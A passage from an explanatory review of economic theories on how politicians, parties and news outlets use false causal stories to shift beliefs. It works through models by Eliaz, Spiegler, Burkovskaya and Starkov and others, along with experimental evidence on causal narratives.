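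### How each side's data refute the other

A more curious public could see that both stories are wrong, because each side's statistics disprove the other side's story. Under the lever story, policy affects the regime only through nationalism, so when nationalism is weak, the regime should fall equally often under hawkish and dovish governments. In the record, when nationalism was weak, the regime fell in all of the hawkish cases but only half of the dovish ones. Under the opportunity story, nationalism is unrelated to policy, yet it was strong in half of the hawkish cases and almost none of the dovish ones.

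Nobody in the theory makes these checks, because people look only at the correlations the storyteller brings up. Eliaz and Spiegler accept that voters might notice the contradictions and start to distrust all such stories, but they think it equally natural for voters to decide that every story is wrong and keep the one that makes them feel better. Voters would also have fewer contradictions to notice if the two sides built their stories around different variables that happened to follow the same statistical pattern.

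If the public chose the narrative that best fit the data, as receivers do in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, it would not be fooled in the long run. A causal graph with an arrow between every pair of variables reproduces the whole record exactly, and anyone who used it would learn that policy has no effect on the regime.

### Stories that get the present right

The opportunity story contains another error, which people could catch without thinking about causes. Governments have followed hawkish policies 59% of the time, and at that rate the story implies that the regime should have fallen in 56% of cases, but it fell in 50%. The lever story gives the correct 50% and misleads people only about what would happen if policy changed.

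Eliaz and Spiegler think the public is less likely to fall for a story that misdescribes the status quo, so they also study what happens without such stories, which they exclude by allowing only perfect graphs. A graph is perfect if, whenever two variables are direct causes of a third, an arrow joins the two. The lever graph is perfect because none of its variables has more than one direct cause. The opportunity graph is imperfect because policy and nationalism are both direct causes of the regime's fate and no arrow joins them.

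Spiegler proves that people who use a perfect graph make estimates that are correct on average, whatever the true probabilities are. An imperfect graph may also produce such estimates for some true probabilities, but not for all of them.

Excluding the opportunity story reverses the bias in the foreign-policy example. With k = 1, the public believes the lever story half the time and backs a policy that is hawkish 34% of the time. The other half of the time, it holds correct beliefs and backs its ideal policy. On average, policy is then hawkish 42% of the time instead of 59%.

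A perfect graph can have many variables and a complicated set of arrows. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that for any story with a perfect graph, there is a simple chain with no more variables that leads people to the same beliefs about what each policy will achieve.

Suppose that in some story, sanctions affect both the economy and nationalism in the rival country, the economy affects nationalism, and the economy and nationalism together decide whether the regime survives. A storyteller can treat the economy and nationalism as one variable, "conditions in the country", and get a chain:

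sanctions → conditions in the country → regime

In larger graphs, merging the wrong variables would change people's beliefs, so the proof divides the graph into overlapping groups where an arrow links every pair of variables. The overlaps between neighbouring groups become the steps of the chain. Some of these steps may be combinations of variables too odd to use in a political speech. Chains can therefore replace more complicated stories only if storytellers have a wide enough choice of variables.

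### Why the public splits in two

The foreign-policy example uses one extra variable and one particular set of probabilities. Eliaz and Spiegler's polarisation theorem is much more general. It covers any collection of stories with perfect graphs that meets two conditions:

- Whatever policies governments have followed in the past, at least one story makes the choice of policy appear to matter.
- For every variable that a storyteller could use, there is a mirror image in which the hawkish and dovish actions have changed places.

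In any equilibrium, the public then backs exactly two policies, one on each side of its ideal. Everyone in this public has the same preferences and access to the same data, so if they all interpreted the data correctly, they would back the ideal policy.

To see why, suppose the public backed only one policy. That policy would be the status quo, and no story with a perfect graph can make the status quo look better than it is. If the policy differed from the ideal, people would be happier going back to the ideal and accepting the truth. If it were the ideal, they could move slightly away from it with almost no loss, and some story would make the move look worthwhile. With k = 1, a move of one percentage point lowers their payoff by 0.0001. Under the lever story, when policy has been hawkish half the time, a dovish move of that size seems to gain about 0.003.

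So the public must back at least two policies. It backs only one on each side of the status quo because the apparent benefit of moving away grows at a constant rate while the cost grows at an increasing rate, so one distance is best. Any way of misreading the data, with or without causal graphs, would split the public if it got the status quo right and could favour either side.

Causal graphs affect the kind of story each side tells. Suppose storytellers can add only one variable besides policy and outcome, but can find a variable with almost any statistical pattern. In a causal chain from policy through that variable to the outcome, the most effective variable takes a particular value whenever the outcome is good or the government takes the action the storyteller favours. Protectionists talk about imports from China because imports are low when the government restricts trade and tend to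 be low when employment is high. Supporters of freer trade would do better to talk about industrial exports.

If outcomes are good half the time and governments have followed each policy equally often, then in the best story for either side, that side's policy has a two-thirds chance of success and the opposing policy has a one-third chance. With k = 1, the public then switches between two policies, one that leans one way two thirds of the time and one that leans the other way two thirds of the time.

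Politics becomes more extreme when stories can misdescribe the status quo and people hardly mind leaving their ideal policy, with people backing policies that are almost entirely hawkish or dovish. Opportunity stories then replace chains because they can raise the apparent chance of success from two thirds to three quarters. The two sides also swap variables, so the variable that hawks would have used as a lever becomes the outside condition in the doves' story.

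These results about the choice of variable apply to stories with three variables. Eliaz and Spiegler leave open whether longer stories have an advantage, and what people would come to believe if they did.

### Do people choose the hopeful story?

The main objection to the theory is that people may not choose stories for the hope they offer. *Competing Narratives in Action* (Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2024) does find that this assumption explains how Americans' beliefs about Covid precautions changed during the pandemic better than assuming they chose the story that fit best. But Ambuehl and colleagues report that direct experimental tests gave the assumption little support. Someone who is unsure which story is right and adopts the most hopeful one is judging her options by the best case, whereas most participants judged them by the worst case.

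In the foreign-policy example, a public that judged every policy by the least hopeful story available could stay at its ideal policy indefinitely. The public dislikes any move away from that ideal, and under the true account, which is one of those available, no policy has more than a 50% chance of success.

Eliaz and Spiegler defend the assumption by arguing that a political mistake does little harm to the person who makes it. A patient who believes a comforting story about a treatment may damage her own health, but a single voter has almost no influence over foreign policy, so believing a comforting story about sanctions does her practically no harm. This defence is weaker for the pandemic, because anyone who wrongly decided that precautions were useless increased her own risk of infection. Angrisani and colleagues still found that beliefs about the pandemic followed people's hopes.

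In their later work on news media, Eliaz and Spiegler argue that people follow outlets that help them believe what they want to believe, such as that their side will win a war or that history will prove them right. They cite studies in psychology, political science and media research in which people want news for reasons beyond its practical use. Readers may pick up a theory of what brings down regimes from a newspaper they find congenial, but choosing the newspaper is different from choosing the theory.

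A voter who faces no consequences for her mistakes is also free to believe a frightening story, as many political stories are. The theory can accommodate some of these stories, because anticipatory utility depends mostly on what people expect from the policy they back. A story in which the other side's policy leads to ruin can still be hopeful if it includes a policy that would prevent it. The theory has more trouble explaining why anyone believes that disaster is coming whatever the government does.

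## How do parties and news media choose the false stories they supply?

In the example of the hawks and doves, everyone wanted the same policy and no organisation promoted either story. A real party has to rally supporters with different tastes. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2024) studies how a story helps it do so. A party's platform combines a policy, a coalition of social groups and a story about what causes some outcome that everyone wants. The platform's support is the chance of a good outcome under the story, multiplied by how readily the groups in the coalition rally behind the policy. The party whose platform has the most support governs.

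### Low taxes and good services

The simplest example has two groups, the left and the right, and only one can govern at a time. Suppose high taxes produce good public services 80% of the time and low taxes never do. Both groups would still rather pay low taxes. On a scale of readiness to rally, the left scores 3 for high taxes and 4 for low taxes, while the right scores 2 for high taxes and 5 for low taxes.

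If everyone knew that services depend on taxes, a low-tax platform would get no support. The left would always govern, taxes would always be high, and services would be good 80% of the time. But two false stories are also available. A "denial" story attributes services to outside forces, such as new technology, so people expect them to be good as often as they have been in the past. A "tribal" story attributes them to whoever is in power, so people look only at that party's record. In the long run, three platforms take turns:

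| Governing group and policy | Story | Share of time | Expected chance of good services | Readiness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, high taxes | High taxes pay for good services | 60% | 80% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Right, low taxes | Services depend on outside forces | 20% | 48% | 5 | 2.4 |
| Left, low taxes | Services are good when the left governs | 20% | 60% | 4 | 2.4 |

Both false stories depend on the good record built up while taxes are high. After a long period of high taxes, services have nearly always been good, so the right can promise low taxes without seeming to put services at risk. Once the right governs, the overall record gets worse. The left's record is still excellent, so it can cut taxes too and campaign on its reputation. That reputation then declines until only the honest platform has enough support. Over the whole cycle, services are good 48% of the time.

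Here, a party can take credit for a policy it has dropped because voters reward good results, a habit that political scientists often argue keeps governments accountable.

### Blaming a group that wants the same policy

With more groups, a party can also gain by leaving some of them out. In another example from Eliaz and colleagues, only a hawkish policy can keep the country safe. The right insists on it, and two left-wing factions refuse to support it. The centre will accept either policy but finds a dovish one more attractive because it demands fewer sacrifices. Suppose the hawkish policy works 80% of the time. The right's readiness to rally behind it is 2, and the centre's is 1. For a dovish policy, the centre's readiness is 4, and each left-wing faction's is 1.

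The right and the centre then govern together half the time, with a hawkish policy and the true story. The centre governs alone a sixth of the time, with a dovish policy and the story that the country is safe when the left is out of power. The centre governs with one left-wing faction the remaining third of the time, also with a dovish policy, and they blame the other faction.

The blame seems plausible because the left never takes part in a hawkish government. Its absence from office is therefore correlated with safety, even though a centre that governs alone follows exactly the policy the left wants. Excluding both factions loses the centre their support, but it raises the expected chance of safety from 40%, the rate in the overall record, to 60%. The centre can't make the more flattering claim that its own presence keeps the country safe, because it is always in office and so its presence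 can't be correlated with safety.

A false story can thus keep a centrist and a left-wing faction that disagree about hawkish policy in one coalition by promising them safety without it. But in the theory, no group joins a coalition whose policy it opposes, so a story cannot unite the right with the left.

More divisions on the left usually give politicians more groups to blame. If two attributes, such as education and religion, divide the left into four groups, the hawkish policy prevails 37.5% of the time instead of 50%. With three attributes, it prevails 30% of the time. But the figure returns to 50% if politicians can blame any combination of groups, including groups that share no attribute.

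Eliaz and colleagues illustrate the stories with the American debate over inflation in 2022. Some Democrats blamed supply chains or price gouging, while conservatives blamed Democrats being in charge. These examples show that such stories exist, but they don't test the theory. The debate also suggests why people can miss the contradiction between a policy and its story, since a politician can promote one in a speech and the other in an interview.

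### What a news outlet gains from a false story

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people prefer news outlets that make them hopeful. Readers who understand what causes what expect the best outcomes when their news is accurate, because accurate news helps them act well. Slanting the facts therefore helps an outlet attract an audience only if the outlet also tells a false story.

The main example, "the American dream", is about people deciding whether to develop a new product. Suppose there is demand for 50 out of 100 product ideas. Because demand attracts competitors, anyone who invests $20,000 has a 30% chance of being first to succeed if there is demand and a 75% chance if there isn't. Being first is worth $100,000 if there is demand and nothing otherwise.

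An honest business magazine would recommend the 50 ideas with demand. Each has an expected gain of $10,000, so the average over all 100 ideas is $5,000.

Another magazine tells readers that success is entirely up to them. It recommends the same 50 ideas and 25 of the others. Its readers know how selective it is, so they correctly put the chance of demand for a recommended idea at two thirds. They also learn, correctly, that 45% of people who invest come first. They multiply the two figures to get a 30% chance of winning $100,000. They therefore expect to gain $10,000 on each of the 75 recommended ideas, or an average of $7,500 across all 100.

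But most of the people who come first do so in markets with no demand. Only 15 of the 75 investors win the $100,000, and their combined winnings equal what all 75 spent. On average, the magazine's readers gain nothing, although they expect 50% more than the honest magazine's readers do.

If the magazine recommended only ideas with demand, nobody would invest in the others, so the success rate in its statistics would be 30%. That rate is correct for the people who use it, so the false story would have no effect. The strategy also depends on success being less likely where it is worth more. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that when good conditions make success both more likely and more valuable, an outlet whose readers are all alike can do no better than tell the truth.

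In a 2024 version of the paper, Eliaz and Spiegler add some readers who know the true model and want news only for its practical use. If there are only a few of them, the outlet keeps its false story but slants its facts less.

### What competition among outlets changes

False stories can also arise when readers differ in their tastes. Suppose now that the chance of being first is 50% with demand and 100% without it, and that the cost of investing is spread evenly across readers from $0 to $100,000. If all news were honest, everyone with a cost below $50,000 would invest whenever there was demand.

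A single platform that controls which outlets people can read does best by splitting them into two camps. Readers with costs below about $27,000 hear that success is up to them, and they always invest. Everyone else hears that success depends on outside forces, and never invests. The two camps hold opposite beliefs about what determines success, even though they have access to the same statistics and neither has learned anything about demand.

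Competing outlets report demand accurately because each is too small to affect the success rates in society's statistics and, for any given story, better information makes readers more hopeful. But they still supply false stories. Readers whose cost of investing is above about $33,000 choose an outlet that attributes success to circumstances alone. When there is demand, a third of people invest and half of those come first, so one person in six succeeds. A reader who ignores the role of effort thinks he has the same one-in-six chance without investing, when his real chance is zero. Readers with costs between $33,000 and $50,000 would have gained by investing when there was demand, but they don't invest because they believe this comforting story.

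In this example, no reader is worse off with competition than with the platform. In other cases some readers are, because competing outlets that persuade them never to invest can harm them more than a platform that urges people to invest in everything.

### Parties whose stories must fit the past

*Ideological Competition* (Izzo, Martin and Callander, 2023) presents a theory in which each of two parties offers an ideology, meaning a model of how policy affects outcomes, and a voter adopts the one that fits past outcomes better. Neither the coalitions nor the magazine's readers compare stories in this way. This voter resembles Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver, except that she has no default model. Izzo and colleagues give the example of Margaret Thatcher's claim that there was no such thing as society. The claim named no policy, but anyone who accepted it would see less reason for the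 government to reduce inequality.

In the simplest version, an outcome equals the size of a policy multiplied by its effect, plus luck. Each party proposes a number for the effect, and the voter picks the one with the smaller sum of squared errors. A party wants her to accept a number that favours its own policy, but if it exaggerates too much, she will choose its rival's. She also has an experience that the parties can't observe, so they don't know exactly which number will fit best. Izzo and colleagues prove that neither party ever offers the true model.

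They also find that parties' ideologies differ more after a period of moderate policy. A number that differs by d from the best-fitting one adds 10d² to the sum of squared errors if the last ten policies were all of size 1, and 90d² if they were all of size 3. For the same loss of fit, parties can therefore exaggerate three times as much after the more moderate policies.

Parties' stories also include matters that no government controls. If a party's policy happened to coincide with some social trend, the party can blame the trend for bad results. Its flattering account of the policy then fits the record better, so the party can exaggerate the policy's merits further. As more of these matters enter politics, the parties disagree more about policy itself.

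### Why the simple story keeps returning to power

In *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (Levy, Razin and Young, 2021), nobody chooses a story strategically. Two groups of voters want the same thing, but one group has a model that leaves out some of the policies that matter. Each group uses all the data to estimate the effects of the policies in its own model. The group that thinks it has more to lose from the other side's policies turns out in greater numbers and wins.

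In their crime example, complex voters know that both policing and social programmes reduce crime, while simple voters believe that only policing does. Suppose a unit of policing adds 4 points to public safety and a unit of social programmes adds 3. The cost of each rises with the square of its size, so the same budget buys either 1 unit of policing or 0.8 units of policing and 0.6 of social programmes. The mixture adds 5 points, compared with 4 for policing alone.

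While complex voters govern, simple voters see 5 points of safety and give policing all the credit. If this went on forever, they would value a unit of policing at 5/0.8, or 6.25 points. They would believe that the complex government was wasting money and that they could produce 6.25 points themselves. This belief motivates them to vote, and they win. In office they produce only 4 points, and their estimate falls. When it drops below 5, complex voters have more at stake and take power back.

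In the long run, simple voters' estimate of policing's effect settles around 5 points, 25% above the true value of 4, and they govern 44% of the time. They exaggerate more and govern less often when the policies they leave out matter more. If social programmes added 4 points and policing 3, simple voters would overrate policing by 67% and govern 37.5% of the time.

Simple voters could notice that something is wrong, because they expect 5 points from their own government and get 4, and expect 4 from the other side and get 5. The theory assumes that they never change their model. Levy and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that people may have no data on policies they consider irrelevant.

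They cite research on American attitudes to crime as evidence of cycles. Public support for tough policy and the growth of imprisonment both declined from 1950 to 1970, rose until the mid-1990s and then declined until 2010, and crime rates do not fully explain the pattern. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Britain. These studies show swings in how tough policy was, but they don't show that voters were crediting the police with the results of social programmes. The American data also cover only sixty years, which is little more than one cycle.

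### Testing a story against one case

All these voters and readers work with statistics, but in *Wasonian Persuasion* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2025), people check a claim against a few past cases, or even one. The title refers to the psychologist Peter Wason, who found that people testing a rule look for cases that confirm it as well as cases that could refute it.

Suppose a drug cures 36% of patients, while 64% of those who don't take it recover anyway. Its maker could claim that everyone who takes the drug is cured. Each patient looks through past cases until he finds someone who took the drug. He takes it himself if that person was cured, so the claim persuades 36% of patients.

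The maker does better with the claim that everyone who wasn't cured had failed to take the drug. Patients now look for someone who wasn't cured. If 300 out of 700 people take the drug, 192 of those 300 are not cured, and 144 of the other 400 are not cured. A patient who finds one of those 144 takes the drug. The chance of finding one among the 336 uncured people is 43%. This equals the share of people already taking the drug, so that share stays the same, even though the drug is harmful and anyone can look at the cases that show this.

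The two claims are logically equivalent. One person who took the drug and was not cured refutes both, but different cases confirm each. For effective drugs, positive claims work better.

In *Election Campaign with Statements*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2026) apply the same test to elections, where the governing party's choices determine which cases voters can find. If each party always follows its favourite policy, voters see only the governing party's policy in action. A party whose policy works 55% of the time can then stay in power indefinitely by praising it, even if the opposition's policy would work 90% of the time. If both policies work less than half the time, every government loses the next election.

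### Who picks the story, and how people judge it

| Theory | Who supplies the story | How people judge it | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliaz and colleagues | Politicians seeking the most support | By the hope it gives, together with their liking for the policy | True and false stories take turns |
| Eliaz and Spiegler | Outlets seeking an audience | By the hope it gives | False stories can survive even accurate news |
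| Izzo and colleagues | Parties seeking support for their policies | By its fit with past outcomes | Voters never hear the true model |
| Levy and colleagues | Nobody, since each group already has its own | They don't judge it | Simple voters exaggerate permanently |
| Eliaz and Rubinstein | A seller who knows the facts | By the first relevant case they find | A false claim can keep a steady share of believers |

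In Izzo and colleagues' theory, parties would exaggerate less if the record were longer and more varied, because exaggeration would then reduce their stories' fit with the record more. The mistakes in the other theories persist with any amount of data.

The theories disagree most about how people judge stories, and the evidence is mixed. In Barron and Fries's experiment, how well a story fit the data mattered to investors. In Angrisani and colleagues' study, hope explained how Americans switched between stories during the Covid pandemic better than fit did. The pandemic result is probably the better guide to politics, because Barron and Fries paid their investors for accuracy and nobody pays voters for it. But the pandemic study concerned personal precautions and did not test how parties or news outlets choose what to tell people.

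## Why is a causal claim easier to establish than to dispel?

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a receiver who, unlike the voters and readers in these theories, asks whether the data rule out every rival explanation. It finds that she is still easy to mislead and hard to correct.

The persuader wants the learner to believe that one thing causes another. He cannot falsify data, but he chooses which variables she learns about and offers a causal graph that connects them. Once she knows about a variable, she sees exactly how it relates to the others she knows about, as though she had unlimited data. Other things being equal, the persuader prefers to use fewer variables, perhaps because people find long explanations confusing.

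A graph is consistent with the data if it correctly implies which variables are related, both overall and among cases that are alike in other respects. A naive receiver accepts any consistent graph, so a persuader can use a correlation alone to convince her of causation in either direction. A sophisticated receiver accepts that one variable affects another only if it does so in every consistent graph.

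### The MBA campaign

People with an MBA tend to earn more than people without one. Burkovskaya and Starkov suppose that ability and social skills make people more likely both to take an MBA and to earn well, and that neither the degree nor pay affects the other. They also suppose that experience raises pay but has no connection with the degree.

A business school launches a campaign with the slogan "Experience + MBA = More Pay!" An employee who looks into it might find figures like these, which are invented but fit the story:

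| | Employees | Highly paid |
|---|---|---|
| MBA, long experience | 100 | 82 |
| MBA, short experience | 100 | 42 |
| No MBA, long experience | 100 | 58 |
| No MBA, short experience | 100 | 18 |

Overall, experience and having an MBA are unrelated, since half of those with an MBA and half of those without one have long experience. But among the highly paid, long experience is less common in those with an MBA (82 out of 124, or 66%) than in those without one (58 out of 76, or 76%).

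This pattern arises when two unrelated things both affect a third. Someone who is highly paid without an MBA probably owes it to something else, such as experience. If high pay led people to take the degree, experienced people would earn more and would therefore have more MBAs, which they don't. Only one graph of the three variables is consistent with the data:

MBA → pay ← experience

Even a sophisticated employee therefore concludes that the degree raises pay. The school misled her by giving her accurate information about one extra variable.

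Her employer doesn't want to pay for a useless degree, so he tells her that ability affects both who gets an MBA and who is highly paid. In this example, 62% of people with an MBA are highly paid, compared with 38% of people without one. Among people of high ability, the figures are 69% and 55%, and among everyone else they are 45% and 31%. The gap is smaller but still there, so she adds ability to her graph and continues to believe that the degree raises pay. The gap disappears only if he also tells her about social skills and she compares people with the same ability and social skills. If there were ten separate common causes, he would have to tell her about all ten.

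### When one or two variables are enough

To convince a sophisticated receiver that X affects Y, the persuader needs X and Y to be correlated and Y to have no effect on X. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that he can then succeed with very little in two cases:

- One extra variable is enough if it affects Y and is uncorrelated with X. Experience did this for the school.
- Two extra variables are enough if X really does affect Y, and if the two are unrelated to each other and affect Y only through X.

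The voter who blames the central bank for inflation is an example of the second case. Suppose that inflation actually makes the bank raise interest rates. The bank can point to supply disruptions and foreign demand, which are unrelated to each other and influence interest rates only through their effect on inflation. If interest rates were just another cause of inflation, they would be unrelated to supply disruptions. They are related, so inflation must affect interest rates rather than the other way around.

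A persuader can use the first method to establish a false link, as the school did. The second method works only when the link is real and X and Y have no common cause. If neither method works, persuasion may require any number of variables, or be impossible.

If Y really affects X, no selection of variables will convince a sophisticated receiver that X affects Y instead. Whatever the persuader leaves out, either no causal graph is consistent with the data she sees, or at least one consistent graph has Y affecting X, so she can't rule out the true direction. This didn't protect against the school's claim because neither pay nor the degree affected the other.

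The persuader also gains nothing by explaining how X affects Y. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove this for a "simple" world, in which two causes of the same effect are uncorrelated unless one directly affects the other. In such a world, the persuasive graph that takes the least effort always links X directly to Y. In Eliaz and Spiegler's foreign-policy example, by contrast, the doves' story depended entirely on its middle step.

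### Removing a link

To show that two correlated variables have no direct link, a persuader has to explain the whole correlation in other ways, by revealing enough variables to block every path that produces it, including every path from a common cause. Until the persuader does this, a direct link can still explain the rest of the correlation. Burkovskaya and Starkov contrast such causal claims with the claim that all swans are white, which is hard to verify but can be refuted by one black swan.

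Sometimes one variable does explain a whole correlation. In the 1940s, an American doctor named Benjamin Sandler argued that sugar caused polio, because epidemics came in summer, when children ate more ice cream. Sales of ice cream, cookies and Coca-Cola fell sharply in his town. The real explanation was warm weather, which increased ice cream sales and also brought children together in swimming pools, where the disease spread.

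In this theory, though, even data on the weather would not strictly refute Sandler. The data on the three variables are also consistent with a chain in which ice cream causes warm weather and warm weather causes polio. Real people would reject that chain because they know something about what can cause what. The theory's receiver lacks that knowledge, so some false links should be easier to remove in practice than the theory implies.

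### Which wrong beliefs can be refuted

A receiver who already has a causal graph keeps it as long as some graph consistent with the new data preserves all of its causal claims. A persuader can therefore refute her only if she believes that one thing affects another when it has no effect, direct or indirect. If she thinks rain causes accidents but has never considered braking distances, her graph is incomplete, and she will add braking distances when she hears about them.

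Burkovskaya and Starkov call a world "rich" if the full data would settle the direction of every arrow. In a rich world, revealing everything refutes any graph with a false causal claim. Often much less is needed. Revealing one new variable that affects Y and is uncorrelated with X is enough to refute a false belief that Y affects X. At most two new variables are needed if the world is simple and rich, X really affects Y, and some variable affects Y only through X.

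This gives the employer a cheaper option than listing every common cause. Suppose a lottery decides who gets a scholarship. The winners are more likely to take an MBA but earn no more than the losers, which they would if the degree raised pay. An employee who hears about the lottery before the school's campaign arrives at this graph:

lottery → MBA ← pay

She now believes that high earnings lead people to take MBAs. This is also false, but it suits the employer, and convincing her of it required only one variable, whereas convincing her of the truth would have required two.

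The order in which the school and the employer speak matters because no graph of the degree, pay, experience and the lottery is consistent with all the data. If the employer speaks first, the school can't use experience to establish its claim. If the school speaks first, the employer can't offer a consistent graph that includes the lottery, and has to go back to ability and social skills. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, receivers judge by fit, so a later speaker can win by explaining the data better, until someone says that the data were inevitable.

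A naive receiver is also vulnerable to what Burkovskaya and Starkov call "persuasion by nitpicking". For example, a voter may correctly believe that inflation makes the central bank raise interest rates, but also believe that wage rises cause inflation, when the reverse is true. A critic of the bank tells her about a minimum-wage law that raised wages and had no connection with inflation. The data now show that she was wrong about wages, so she throws out her whole causal graph and accepts the critic's new one, in which interest rates cause inflation. The trick would have failed if she had discarded only the mistaken part.

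### A receiver who suspects unseen causes

The school's campaign works because the employee never imagines a cause that nobody has mentioned. Burkovskaya and Starkov defend this assumption by pointing out that a hidden cause, such as God's will or a conspiracy, can explain any data. But without the assumption, a causal claim would be much easier to dispel.

*A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) shows what people can still learn if they allow for hidden causes. The pattern in the school's figures then shows only that pay doesn't cause people to have an MBA or experience. The central bank's evidence is much stronger because it includes two unrelated causes of inflation, each related to interest rates only through inflation. This pattern still proves that inflation affects interest rates and that no hidden common cause produces the correlation.

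An employee who allowed for hidden causes would also learn the truth from experience and the lottery together. She would see from experience that pay doesn't lead to the degree, and from the lottery that the degree doesn't lead to pay. She could then conclude that something else must cause both, even without hearing of ability or social skills.

Economists often test causal claims this way. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of the American draft lottery, which researchers used to study the effects of military service. Because chance decided who served, they didn't have to list all the ways soldiers usually differ from civilians.

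Burkovskaya and Starkov discuss a similar study that compared American workplaces where a vote to unionise narrowly passed with those where it narrowly failed. Wages were about the same in both, so unions don't seem to have raised them. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's theory, workers who hear this conclude that high wages lead to unions. The comparison doesn't show that, and workers who allowed for hidden causes would not infer it.

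### How far a wrong graph can inflate a correlation

Most audiences check much less than either of these receivers. *Cheating with Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2020) considers an analyst whose audience checks only that his model describes each variable accurately on its own, including how much it varies. The analyst uses real data and standard methods, but chooses the variables and the graph.

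Take a drug company that wants to show that a higher dose improves ten-year survival. It can't wait ten years, so it picks a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, and assumes a chain:

dose → biomarker → survival

The estimated correlation between dose and survival is then the correlation between dose and biomarker multiplied by the correlation between biomarker and survival. Suppose the drug does nothing, so the true correlation is zero. The company wants a biomarker that is closely related to both dose and survival, but the squares of those two correlations can't add up to more than 1. Its best choice is a biomarker with a correlation of about 0.71 with each, which produces a false correlation of 0.5 between dose and survival.

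Longer chains do better. If r is the true correlation and n is the number of variables in the model, the largest possible estimate is:

[cos(arccos(r) / (n − 1))]^(n − 1)

When r is zero, this formula gives 0.65 with four variables, 0.73 with five and 0.90 with thirteen. With enough variables it approaches 1 whatever the true correlation is. A true correlation of −0.5 can become +0.78 with ten variables. The formula assumes normally distributed variables or a linear model. For variables with two equally likely values, no chain can turn a true correlation of zero into more than 0.37.

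An analyst needs a wide choice of variables to get close to these limits. In *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss found that, in World Health Organization data, choosing the middle variable from ten candidates produced only a modest false correlation, while choosing from several hundred brought it close to 0.5. For example, the correlation across countries between urban population and deaths from liver cancer is 0.05, but the estimate rises to 0.43 when coal consumption is the middle variable. The chain sounds plausible, since cities might burn coal and coal might cause cancer.

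Burkovskaya and Starkov's sophisticated receiver would reject this chain because it implies a clear correlation between cities and liver cancer that isn't in the data. But if she treated 0.05 as zero, the only graph consistent with the data would have liver cancer deaths causing coal consumption. Checking a graph against all the data does little to protect someone who rules out unseen causes.

### Finding an argument and checking one

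Wojtowicz argues that a persuasive case is like a mathematical proof, easier to check than to find, which may be why people take explanations from others. But his printed argument has a gap. It considers a lawyer who wants to make a juror certain of a claim, and it includes only facts compatible with that claim. Each extra fact can then only help, so the lawyer should present them all and has nothing to search for.

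The result still holds when the lawyer needs to reach some level of belief short of certainty. Suppose each fact rules out several innocent explanations, but also one of the ways the defendant could be guilty. The lawyer then wants to rule out the innocent explanations with as few facts as possible. This is the set-cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

The result applies less widely to models than Wojtowicz suggests. Against a fully open receiver, Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuader can calculate his best model with one line of arithmetic, so finding it is hard only if something restricts the models he can use. Selecting facts is also easy if each fact is a separate measurement that points one way or the other, because the persuader can just report the ones that favour him.

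Checking is also quick only in a limited sense. The juror needs a list of every possible state of the world and its probability, and the list doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no question. She also accepts the reported facts without asking why the lawyer chose them. She can confirm that these facts support the claim, but she can't rule out that the facts he left out would overturn it.

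The employer had a different difficulty. Given the true graph, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of variables that removes a link. But that set may be too long for anyone to sit through, and in practice the employer doesn't have the true graph.

### Correcting a false causal claim

Immigration and crime are correlated in aggregate data, largely because immigrants tend to settle in cities and in economically distressed areas. Studies designed to isolate the effect of immigration find no effect on overall crime. A fact-checker who explains only that immigrants live in cities leaves part of the correlation unexplained, and Burkovskaya and Starkov argue that this is why people continue to believe that immigration causes crime.

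Fact-checkers could report the comparisons that isolate the effect instead of listing every common cause of immigration and crime. This should work better with people who accept that a correlation can have causes they haven't heard of. Explaining the common causes before a false claim spreads would also help, since someone who already knows about ability and social skills has no reason to believe the business school's claim.

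Nobody has tested whether people rule out rival causes, as this theory assumes, or just pick the explanation that fits best. If they go by fit, a fact-checker may not need a complete list of rival causes, but the other side may respond with a better-fitting story. Teaching people to suspect hidden causes would protect them from the MBA campaign, but someone who sees a hidden cause behind everything can also dismiss the fact-checker's evidence.

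## How far do causal stories shift beliefs in experiments, surveys and public debate?

The employee in the MBA example read the data exactly as the theory predicts. To test whether real people do something similar, researchers have to separate two ways a story can persuade. It can supply a causal model, which is a claim about what affects what. A dry example is "Higher interest rates discourage borrowing, and less borrowing slows inflation." A story can also be vivid, with characters, suspense or a shocking event that stirs people's feelings and stays in their memory. A diner's account of finding a beetle in the soup is vivid, though it explains very little about restaurants.

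Eliaz and Spiegler's theory is about causal models, so evidence that people enjoy or remember vivid stories doesn't support it.

### Stories about triangles

Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, removed the vividness by telling people stories about symbols. Participants saw a record with 16 rows. Each row showed a choice (blue or green), an outcome (on or off) and a third variable that was either a triangle or a hash sign:

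| Choice | Outcome | Symbol | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | On | Triangle | 4 |
| Blue | Off | Hash | 4 |
| Green | On | Hash | 4 |
| Green | Off | Hash | 4 |

The outcome is on half the time with either colour, so the choice of colour makes no difference to it. But the triangle appears with only one combination of choice and outcome, just as nationalism was strong only when a hawkish policy coincided with the regime's survival. Participants decided how often to choose blue. They earned $1 if the outcome was on and paid more the further they moved from 50%. Anyone who counted the rows would have stayed at 50%.

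Participants then read a piece of advice. Some were told a lever story, in which triangles appear only with blue and the outcome is always on when there is a triangle, and were advised to choose blue. Others were told an opportunity story, in which blue always goes with off when there is a hash sign, and were advised to choose green to counteract this. Both stories describe the record accurately. If people multiplied the correlations together as Eliaz and Spiegler assume, the lever story would lead them to choose blue 75% of the time, and the opportunity story between 22% and 41% of the time.

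About 1,500 Americans did this task online. Those who read the lever story chose blue 18 percentage points more often than those who read the opportunity story. Charles and Kendall assigned the stories at random, so this is a causal effect. The results were similar among 103 students in a London laboratory. The effect is in the predicted direction, but the theory predicts a gap of at least 34 points, almost twice as large.

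Some participants may simply have followed the advice. To check this, Charles and Kendall also showed the lever story with a record in which the symbol was unrelated to anything, so the pattern in the story was absent. Almost half of the online participants still moved towards blue, but excluding them hardly changed the results for the first record.

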